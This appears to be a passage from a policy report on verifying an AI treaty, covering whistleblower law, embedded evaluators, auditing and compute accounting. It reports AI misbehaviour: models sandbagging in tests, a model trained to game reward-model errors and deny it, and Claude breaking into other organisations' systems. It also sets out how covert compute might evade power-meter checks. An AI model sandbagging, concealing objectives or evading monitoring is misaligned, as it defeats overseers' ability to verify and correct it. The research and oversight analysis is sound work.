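The engineer can't rely on the amendment yet, because Congress was still arguing over other parts of the defence bill on 12 November (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). She could even lose some protection if a separate Senate draft becomes law. That draft would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), which could include SB 53, depending on its wording.

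Trade secret law also limits whom she can tell. Since 2016, a federal statute has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity doesn't cover disclosures to an international verifier. If she gave the verifier confidential details of the training method, the developer could sue her and prosecutors could charge her. Her safest course today is to see a lawyer and then report to an American agency, which could pass the tip on. But this only helps the verifier if that agency wants the breach to come out.

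### Europe and China

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive is broader. An informant needs only reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and if she is treated badly afterwards, the employer has to prove that her report wasn't the reason. She may go public if the authorities don't act in time, normally within three months, or if the danger is imminent. The directive has applied to violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the EU's AI Office has run an encrypted channel for anonymous reports since November 2025.

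The engineer in San Francisco could use that channel, but European law would do little to stop a Californian employer from firing her. It also wouldn't protect an employee in Paris who reported a breach of a treaty the EU had signed but not yet written into its own law, unless France had extended that protection to such reports.

China has no whistleblower law specifically for AI staff. Its cybersecurity law lets anyone report violations and requires the authorities to keep the informant's identity confidential. Since 2021, market regulators have offered up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for tips about serious violations, with larger rewards for insiders. Both channels lead to Chinese authorities. An employee who sent the same tip to a foreign verifier could face prosecution for passing state secrets or intelligence abroad, which can carry the death penalty in the most serious cases.

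Reporting to local officials may not work either if the developer brings their region growth and prestige. In the 2010s, local governments in China's Hebei province under-reported air pollution to protect their industries, until the central government sent its own inspection teams. A treaty that included China would therefore need a Chinese law making it legal for employees to report directly to the verifier.

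### AI employees who spoke out

Most public disclosures by AI employees in 2025 and 2026 have been warnings about risk, often from people who had already resigned. In February 2026, several safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in the autumn and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

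The most influential warning came from a researcher named Coxon, who left Anthropic in September after three years working on pretraining there and at OpenAI. His resignation letter had more than 100 million views within days and led three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate to back one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

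A public letter suits a general warning better than a report of a breach. The engineer's evidence is confidential, so she could not publish it without breaking her contract. If she did publish it, the developer would also learn which records to delete.

Some employees have lost their jobs after raising concerns, though the company usually gave another reason. Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, dismissed its head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, in September 2025. He sued, alleging that the company had punished him for warning that its robots could fracture a human skull. Figure said it dismissed him because of his performance. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. They add that almost nobody in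 her position can prove retaliation.

The case most relevant to a treaty is OpenAI's dismissal of three members of its safety staff around 1 October 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, the outside group OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face hack. Korbak says the company told him, verbally and not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Jasmine Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email, using access it had given her for recruiting and failed to remove when she asked. Mikita Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

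OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three fired researchers handled information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the three wrote in an open letter that colleagues were now "afraid to speak". Staff who talk to a treaty's inspectors would face the same danger unless the rules specified beforehand what they may disclose.

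None of these people is publicly known to have given a regulator evidence of a specific violation. Confidential reports may exist, since a successful one would stay out of the news. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised figures on such reports.

### What a treaty could add

A treaty could make a report to the verifier lawful everywhere. The fullest attempt at this is *Article X* of a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It covers anyone who in good faith gives credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation, including employees, suppliers, contractors and public officials. It also covers relatives and close associates whom the disclosure puts at risk. An engineer wouldn't have to prove a danger or identify an American law that the developer had broken.

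The article also voids any contract that limits such reports. In 2024 an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but other developers' agreements still silence staff. In November 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind asked to be released from theirs so they could discuss AI's risks, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. LawAI notes that even an unenforceable agreement can deter employees, because they can't be sure in advance that a court would reject it. A treaty that voids these agreements would remove that doubt, as long as employees know about it.

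States must also ban retaliation, including prosecution and visa cancellation, which matters in an industry that employs many foreigners. They must set up reporting channels that connect to the verifier's own and allow anonymous reports. Mistreating an informant or leaking their name would itself violate the treaty. These protections would still need national laws, because a Californian judge deciding whether the developer may fire the engineer would apply American law.

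### Routine visits to the verifier

Baker and colleagues point out that the usual tools for private communication online don't protect employees who are under video surveillance or whose computers someone has tampered with. They propose that the developer regularly send all relevant employees to a nearby office that the verifier controls. Because they all go and stay for the same length of time, a visit doesn't reveal who talked.

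At the office, the engineer could look at the developer's declarations about her work. The developer loads them onto a single computer, and a representative of the developer and one of the verifier stand in the room where neither can see the screen. The verifier doesn't read the declarations, but it takes a hash of them to check that the engineer saw the version the developer filed. If the three-day job is missing or is listed as inference, she can tell the verifier in private.

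The developer might leave awkward employees off the list or send impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the names against publications and social media, and testing whether visitors know what their supposed job requires. Each impostor would also learn of the deception and could report it.

The visits would take little of the officials' time. If 500 employees each met two officials for half an hour twice a year, the officials would spend 1,000 hours a year between them, less than one full-time job. For a huge supplier such as TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees, Baker and colleagues would limit the visits to the most relevant staff.

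Delay is a bigger problem. If visits happen every six months, an employee who notices a possible breach on a random day waits three months on average for the next one. She could ask for an earlier visit, but that would identify her. More frequent visits would shorten the wait, and an online channel could stay open for staff the developer doesn't watch closely.

Visits would help most when bystanders know about the breach. If visits raised each person's yearly chance of reporting from 0.1 to 1 per cent, a group of fifty would become about eight times as likely to expose a breach, but a group of three would still rarely expose one. Nobody has tried the scheme, so its effect on employees is unknown.

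Developers will worry that staff could reveal trade secrets during these visits. Baker and colleagues propose that the developer and the verifier agree in advance on the questions and on how much an employee may disclose. Employees would not discuss model weights, data or code. The verifier may ask only the agreed questions, so an employee can tell the developer if an official pressed for more. The engineer needs to pass on only four or five facts about the job, none of which would help a competitor much.

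### Interviews and signed statements

A verifier can also use these visits to question people who do not intend to report anything. Detailed questions should work better than "Do you know of any violation?" If six engineers separately describe what the cluster did in the first week of March, and four remember a large job that the other two leave out, the verifier has a specific job to investigate. But people who have agreed on a story can tell it consistently, and if only three people are involved in a breach, there may be nobody outside the group to contradict them.

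Lie detectors wouldn't solve this. Suppose a machine caught 80 per cent of liars and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of honest people, which is probably better than real machines do. If three of 500 employees were accomplices, it would flag two or three of them and about fifty innocent people. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

Interviews should be compulsory for every employee, so that nobody has to volunteer. The search for weapons in Iraq shows the problem with voluntary interviews. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private, and to take them and their families abroad for the interviews. By March 2003 the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons,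 so the refusals were not evidence of guilt. The scientists had good reason to fear what their government would think of anyone who agreed.

A verifier could also ask employees to sign statements, for example that they know of no training on the cluster beyond the declared runs. American law similarly requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports, and wilfully signing a false certificate can bring up to 20 years in prison. An employee who would have kept quiet about a breach may refuse to sign a false statement, and signing one is simpler to prosecute than the breach itself.

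Signed statements can also discourage later reporting, because an employee who signs a false one under pressure has committed an offence and has more to lose by telling the truth. The law could let people correct a statement within, say, a year without punishment. The wording also matters, because an engineer can honestly say whether she knows of any job above 1,000 chips missing from the list, but confirming that "the company complies with the treaty" would require a legal opinion.

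### Confirming the tip

The verifier's first step should not reveal the engineer. If an inspector asks about the three-day job the morning after her visit, the developer will check who visited the day before. With 500 employees visiting every six months, about 19 go each week, so waiting a month would spread suspicion over roughly 80 people. But waiting won't protect her if only four people could have known about the job. A routine inspection would protect her better if it covered a whole quarter's logs at several sites and the inspector looked up hundreds of jobs, including this one.

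The check can take place inside the developer's building. The inspector compares the job's entry in the logs with the storage records and the list of approved runs, and takes away only the result of that comparison and the size of the job. If the verifier had approved the run, the inquiry ends and the developer never learns that anyone complained.

If the developer can't account for the job, *Article X* allows a challenge inspection, which the verification body demands because it suspects a violation. A majority of the body's executive council must approve the inspection, and the state must then give access within 24 hours. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This works well against someone carrying out chips, but 24 hours is ample time to delete files inside the building. The verification body would do better to secure a copy of the logs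 before calling for the inspection.

The article also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, so each inspection spent on a false tip leaves fewer for real breaches. That is another reason to begin with the quiet check.

### Rewards without fines

The US Securities and Exchange Commission runs the best-known reward scheme for informants. It pays 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects from a case, provided the penalties exceed $1 million. Baker and colleagues put its awards for 2023 at $600 million, but Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) reports only $60 million for the 2025 fiscal year. An employee can't count on income that varies this much. The engineer could use the scheme only if the breach also violated securities law, for instance because the developer had told investors that it obeyed the treaty.

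A treaty that collects no fines cannot pay employees who report breaches a percentage of them. Its members could instead fund rewards with a small annual charge on declared chips. At $10 for each H100, about the price of renting one for five hours, the owner of the reference cluster would pay $1 million a year, and a developer with OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would pay $17 million. The fund could pay a fixed reward for each confirmed breach, whatever the developer's home state did about it. Negotiators would have to agree on the charge, but it is small compared with what developers spend on compute.

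Rewards may also tempt people to make false accusations. Baker and colleagues would pay only for claims that the verifier can confirm independently. That would screen out most made-up accusations, but an employee with access to the cluster could still create a real violation by starting a forbidden fine-tuning run alone, then report it and collect the reward.

The scheme therefore has to exclude anyone who planned or started the breach. It should not exclude everyone who took part, because a small fine-tuning run may have no other witnesses. The antitrust rewards described earlier exclude only leaders and people who coerced others, and an AI scheme could use the same rule.

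### What happens to the engineer

Even with good legal protection, the engineer may lose her job and win compensation only years later. Under the defence-bill amendment, she could sue for retaliation, and her employer couldn't force the dispute into private arbitration. But other developers might not hire her, and if a court ordered her reinstatement, she would return to colleagues who know she reported the breach. The reward fund could cover her salary and legal costs from the day she is dismissed, and recover the money from the employer if she wins.

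An employee whose government wants to hide the breach may need to leave the country. *Article X* requires member states to offer informants and their families asylum, travel documents, and help on the way. However, the employee's government can confiscate her passport or detain a relative before anyone else hears about the breach. The verifier could reduce this risk by waiting until the family is abroad before acting on the tip, but this would give the developer more time to destroy the evidence.

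## Audits and inspectors inside the company

An inspector already working in the building could find the engineer's three-day job without waiting for her to report it. Other industries use two kinds of outsider for such checks. Auditors visit a company to compare its claims with its records, and resident inspectors do similar work full-time from an office on the site.

### Where an auditor would look

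The four breaches leave evidence in different systems. An auditor would compare records that different people keep for different reasons, because a developer would have to falsify all of them consistently to hide a breach.

| Breach | Where to start | What to compare it with | What would need explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited fine-tuning | The log of jobs on the cluster | Storage records and the register of model hashes | A job that saved new weights without approval |
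| Hidden capability research | The code repository | Approved research plans | A new training method that appears in no plan |
| Banned internal deployment | Access lists and usage logs | The budget that paid for the inference | A product team paying for a model it may not use |
| Misreported training | The declaration | Speed readings and internal budgets | A budget for 35 days and a report of 26 |

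Finance records are easy to overlook, but they can contain evidence of a breach. Many large companies charge each team for the chips it uses, and managers watch these charges because they have to justify them. A developer that disguised a fine-tuning run as customer traffic would have to charge it to the team that serves customers, whose manager might ask why costs had risen. If the developer paid specialists to write forbidden training data, the accounts department would still have the invoices even if a researcher deleted the files.

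Code repositories keep every earlier version of the code, with the author and date of each change. An engineer who removes a forbidden method from the current version leaves it in the history. Somebody could rewrite the history, but it would then no longer match the copies on other engineers' computers.

### Choosing what to see

Auditors who read only what a company hands over can check whether the documents agree with each other, but they can't tell what is missing. Accountants find invented entries by "vouching", which means starting from an entry in the accounts and looking for the receipt. They find omissions by "tracing", which means starting from a receipt and looking for the entry. An undeclared training run is an omission, so an auditor looking for one has to start from records outside the declaration.

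Repair tickets for broken chips would be a good record for an auditor to check. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed about 78 per cent of them to hardware. At that rate, a run at the draft treaty's post-training cap would have about one hardware fault on average, and roughly a two-in-three chance of at least one, whether it used 1,000 chips for three days or the whole reference cluster for 42 minutes. The auditor could look up which job each broken chip was running and check whether the developer had declared it.

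The auditor can also sort jobs by size. A job on 1,000 chips for three days takes 72,000 chip-hours. The reference cluster has about 218 million chip-hours in a quarter, enough for at most about 3,000 such jobs, which is few enough to check them all. A developer could split the run into smaller jobs, but each would have to load the weights that the previous one saved, and the storage records would connect them.

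Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 when €1.9 billion of its supposed cash turned out not to exist. According to the *Financial Times*, its auditor, the accounting firm EY, had for several years relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. A financial auditor can usually ask a bank, but when a developer trains on its own chips, no equivalent outsider knows what those chips did. An AI auditor therefore has to get independent confirmation from records and staff inside the company.

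Collecting material for an outsider can reveal incidents that a company's own search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. Although Anthropic was cooperating, its search had missed a set of transcripts, which the company discovered in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth case.

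### METR's staff at Anthropic

In October 2026, AI developers began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and workspace.

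Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. Anthropic can require redactions of sensitive information, but METR can then disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information.

Anthropic compares the team to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. But the regulator sends those examiners, and the bank can't tell them to leave. Before the terms came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. He also cited METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the standards for financial auditors.

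The first objection is more serious for a treaty, because no law requires Anthropic to keep METR inside the company. An honest company would embarrass itself by ending the arrangement, and Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators. But a company hiding a serious breach may accept the embarrassment to avoid being caught.

Another weak point is that a developer may pay its own evaluators. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as a second evaluator, and both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic pays Accenture even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also concedes, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that no standards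 yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

Under the largest published plan, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will study whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone monitoring a model's reasoning would notice.

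METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within that run and examine saved checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks and the monitoring records. But a developer secretly fine-tuning a model would do so in a different run, which METR's agreement doesn't cover.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks more like contract work than an audit, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience.

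Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends. Transluce accepts no payment apart from computing costs, equipment and desks.

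Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models, the models that matter most for a ban on internal deployment. Its full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A treaty could keep the same results from the public, as long as the verifier also received the full report.

The rules on talking to staff would be a bigger obstacle. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The engineer in San Francisco therefore couldn't quietly tell Apollo about the three-day job. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained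 to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That would work reasonably well for a safety study, but treaty inspectors who asked the company for permission to interview an employee would show it which person to worry about.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

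American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each plant and moves them after seven years at most, so they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

Federal rules require a nuclear plant's owner to give Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors rent-free office space. Inspectors get immediate access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees" once they have identified themselves and followed the safety rules. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The NRC recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, but each inspector works for the government. This is close to the pooled funding that Anthropic says it would prefer.

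| Arrangement | Length | What the outsiders can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing, by the company's pledge | Employee-like access | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Agreed models, records and staff | Apollo Research, but OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models and selected tests | Transluce, but OpenAI can request redactions and internal-only models are off limits |
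| NRC at a nuclear plant | Permanent | What a regular employee can reach | The NRC |

The NRC can fine a plant or order it to shut down, but its two resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio did not prevent a serious failure there. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a roughly football-sized hole through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin steel lining. The corrosion had been going on for years, and the inspectors had not recognised the meaning of visible signs such as rust that kept clogging air filters.

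The company had also misled the regulator. In autumn 2001 the NRC was considering ordering a shutdown at the end of the year so that staff could check for cracks. The company persuaded the NRC to wait until February, partly by exaggerating how thorough its past inspections of the lid had been. It later accepted that its employees had knowingly made false statements, and paid $28 million.

A resident inspector at an AI developer would have an even harder job, because a breach would leave no visible physical sign such as rust. The verifier should therefore give its inspectors specific routine checks, such as reviewing repair tickets, as well as the right to walk around the site. Inspectors would also need enough training to understand what an unusual job in the log might mean.

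### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best recent test of what outside auditors can learn about an AI developer. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models as of 15 July were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's October assessment of that argument. METR worked entirely from the internal version of the report and did not yet have employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

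METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that the report's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

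The review shows that an auditor who reads a fuller version of a document can reach a different view from the public. Because the review relied on Anthropic's own report, it could identify weak arguments but not facts that the report omitted. It also appeared on 20 October, more than three months after the date the report described, which is enough time for a developer to complete and delete many fine-tuning runs.

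METR had much more access for its next reviews, so it could comment on the models themselves as well as on the quality of Anthropic's reasoning. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier version of the same argument in May, it had objected that Anthropic relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey.

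The public can't check much of this. A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, and it would apply even more under a treaty that restricts capability research. But other governments would then have to trust inspectors whose evidence they couldn't see, unless each of the main powers had its own inspectors.

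METR also had to judge questions that have no settled answer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. A treaty could avoid some of this difficulty, because whether a run used more than 10^23 FLOP is a much narrower question than whether a model might undermine human control. Auditors looking for hidden capability research, however, would still have to decide what counts as capability research.

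Companies sometimes share internal models with auditors before release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies provided their most capable internal models and information on how staff used them. METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically, whether or not anyone releases a model. A verifier that enforces a halt would need such a schedule because a developer might never release its model.

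### Models that hide what they can do

An auditor may want to test a model directly to check compliance with the fine-tuning and deployment rules. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that it is deliberately underperforming to hide an ability, which researchers call "sandbagging". A developer could train a model to sandbag, and a model might also do it on its own after recognising a test.

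In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues built "password-locked" models, which they trained to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. An auditor can't realistically guess the password. If it is ten random letters, there are about 1.4×10^14 possibilities, and trying a thousand a second would take more than 2,000 years on average. But further training on a few good demonstrations of a task was often enough to restore the full ability.

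The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a harder version in December 2025. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) under certain conditions. A second team questioned the models, examined their internal workings and trained them further, but couldn't reliably tell which ones were sandbagging. Questioning failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated weaker ones.

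Further training again worked best at recovering the hidden abilities, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough. But the training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that anyone hid anything.

A treaty could apply its capability limit to a model's score after a short, standard round of further training. A developer would then gain little from a password lock, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password, and auditors would not have to prove that the developer had hidden the ability deliberately. The auditors would need permission to train a copy of the model, which could stay on the developer's premises. They would also need the developer's best data for the task, or their own, since training on poor examples might not restore the ability.

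Auditors have had some success in finding hidden motives, though these are harder to define than hidden abilities. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents about 52 errors in the systems that score AI answers. One document claimed that these systems give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit the supposed errors, including some it had only read about, and further training taught it not to admit this.

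Four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and did not find it. Four teams are too few to measure the value of each kind of access, but the result suggests that auditors should insist on more access than a customer has.

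Marks and his colleagues gave the winning teams the real training data. A treaty auditor might not have that advantage, because a developer committing a breach would probably remove the incriminating part. An auditor who relies on training data must first establish that the data are complete, for instance by checking storage records from the time of the run.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Someone who watches a model throughout training can see abilities appear before anyone has a reason or opportunity to hide them.

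### Automated code review and internal audit

No inspector could read everything a developer's staff and AI agents write. An AI system could do a first pass inside the company's own network, so no code would have to leave. Anthropic's second search for break-ins, for example, covered about 481 million transcripts. A simple first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

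Searching for an internet address is easier than recognising forbidden research. A reviewing model would recognise such research more reliably if the rules required developers to register research plans, because it could then look for code that doesn't match any plan. The verifier should choose and control that model, since a developer could tune its own to overlook certain changes. The verifier also has to confirm that the code in the repository is the code that ran on the chips.

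Internal auditors are employees who check a company's other departments, and they already understand its systems. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper's internal audit team at WorldCom, an American telephone company, uncovered $3.8 billion in ordinary costs that executives had recorded as investments. The outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed the fraud. Cooper's team worked partly at night, after the finance chief had asked her to postpone the audit, and she took the findings to the board's audit committee.

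An AI developer could set up a similar team with the right to go straight to the board. This would help most against a breach that the leadership doesn't know about. If the board approved the breach, the team would need to report to the verifier as well. Even an honest oversight body may not use its powers. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so.

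### Entering against the company's wishes

All arrangements so far to embed auditors or inspectors at AI developers depend on the developer's consent. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had some powers that don't require consent. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the documents aren't enough to determine whether the provider is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model through an online interface or to its source code.

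A company that refuses risks a fine, and the Commission can also restrict the sale of its model in the EU. That restriction is a weaker threat when the developer never meant to sell the model that breaches the treaty.

The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time, since formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI could begin as early as December, according to Stanciuc's report. If the Commission goes ahead, the cases should show how much access it can get to models that a company was still testing.

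The EU AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models don't include the surprise searches that the European Commission uses against cartels. During these searches, officials can enter offices, copy files and seal rooms overnight. When they returned to a sealed room at the German energy company E.ON in 2006, they found signs that somebody had broken the seal. The Commission fined E.ON €38 million without having to prove that any document was missing. An AI treaty could punish tampering with logs in the same way, which would help when a deleted file was the only proof of the original breach.

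*Article X* would let inspectors enter through challenge inspections, which need a majority vote of the executive council and 24 hours' notice. These are limited to 20 a year, though the council can change the limit. A member state can request an inspection, or the verification body's own analysts can prompt one, and the council may ask for more information before it votes. Both the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the individual inspectors, so the article provides for lists of inspectors approved in advance. Without such lists, a state could delay an inspection by objecting to everyone on the team.

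The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar procedure, but a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. A state's allies would find this harder to block than an inspection under *Article X*, which needs a majority in favour. But the chemical inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after reaching the country before they can enter the site, which would be far too slow when the evidence is computer files.

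No state has ever asked for a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Publicly accusing another government is a serious diplomatic step, and a search that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. The verifier of an AI treaty might therefore rarely get the votes to inspect a single company over a fine-tuning run, even if it is allowed 20 inspections a year.

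When the U.S. Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required the government to get a criminal search warrant for any challenge inspection that the site's owner refuses. A judge grants one only on evidence that makes a violation probable. If Congress attached the same condition to an AI treaty, the engineer's job number and dates might be enough, but a vague suspicion about a company's rapid progress probably would not.

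Resident inspectors could reduce the damage from the 24-hour delay. If they took a hash of the cluster's job log every night, the developer could still delete entries before the challenge team arrived, but the changed log would no longer match the recorded hash, and the developer would have to explain the mismatch.

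## Technical checks on chips the developer owns

The developer can still write a false entry in the job log before the nightly hash. Technical checks compare the log with evidence from the chips, such as the power they draw, the data they exchange and the results they produce. So far, researchers have tested most of these checks on single chips, small models or simulated data.

### Compute accounting

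For compute accounting, the verifier must first confirm that the declared jobs really ran, because a developer could invent jobs to account for compute used on hidden work. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare the declared jobs with everything the cluster did.

The simplest is to count chip-hours. Electricity meters on the servers show how long the chips were active, and the verifier estimates how many of those hours the declared work explains:

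chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (rated FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful work. It ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job and the skill of the engineers, so the verifier has to estimate it. If the verifier assumes 40 per cent for the earlier training run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP, it will expect the run to take 35 days on the reference cluster. A developer that really reached 50 per cent would finish in 28 days, and could use the whole cluster for another week while the verifier attributed that time to the declared run. But if the verifier assumes 50 per cent to be safe, an honest developer at 40 per cent can't explain a fifth of its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest developers to reach the assumed utilisation.

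The verifier can also estimate operations from electricity:

total operations = Σ (power in watts × operations per second per watt × seconds)

An H100 draws about 700 watts under full load. At 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, it does about 5.7×10^11 FLOP per second per watt. The chips in the reference cluster draw 70 megawatts, so the formula gives about 3.5×10^24 FLOP per day.

The middle term, the energy per operation, is the difficult one because it depends on the number format, the numbers themselves and the chip's clock speed, all of which the developer controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that energy per operation varied by a factor of 25 on an A100, the H100's predecessor.

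They then calculated how much hidden work even a perfect power meter could miss, as a share of the chip's capacity (the most operations it could do in the same time in the declared number format). If the verifier has only the meter and knows the declared work's number format, the limit is 1.16. The limit can exceed 1 because chips work faster in simpler formats. This is a worst case that may be impossible to reach, but in real tests the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity without using more energy than honest work could explain.

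The limit falls to 0.34 if the verifier also reruns the declared work to measure how much energy it needs. But this helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, and no deployable tool can yet measure that reliably. With further assumptions about the type of hidden work and the power the chip uses for other things, Kimpson and colleagues lower the limit to 0.059. If the same share applied to the reference cluster, the cluster could still hide up to 1.8×10^26 operations a year.

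Baker and colleagues' third option is to compare a chip's power draw or data traffic over time with the pattern expected from the declared work. Most of the recent experiments have tested this kind of check.

### What a small error leaves room for

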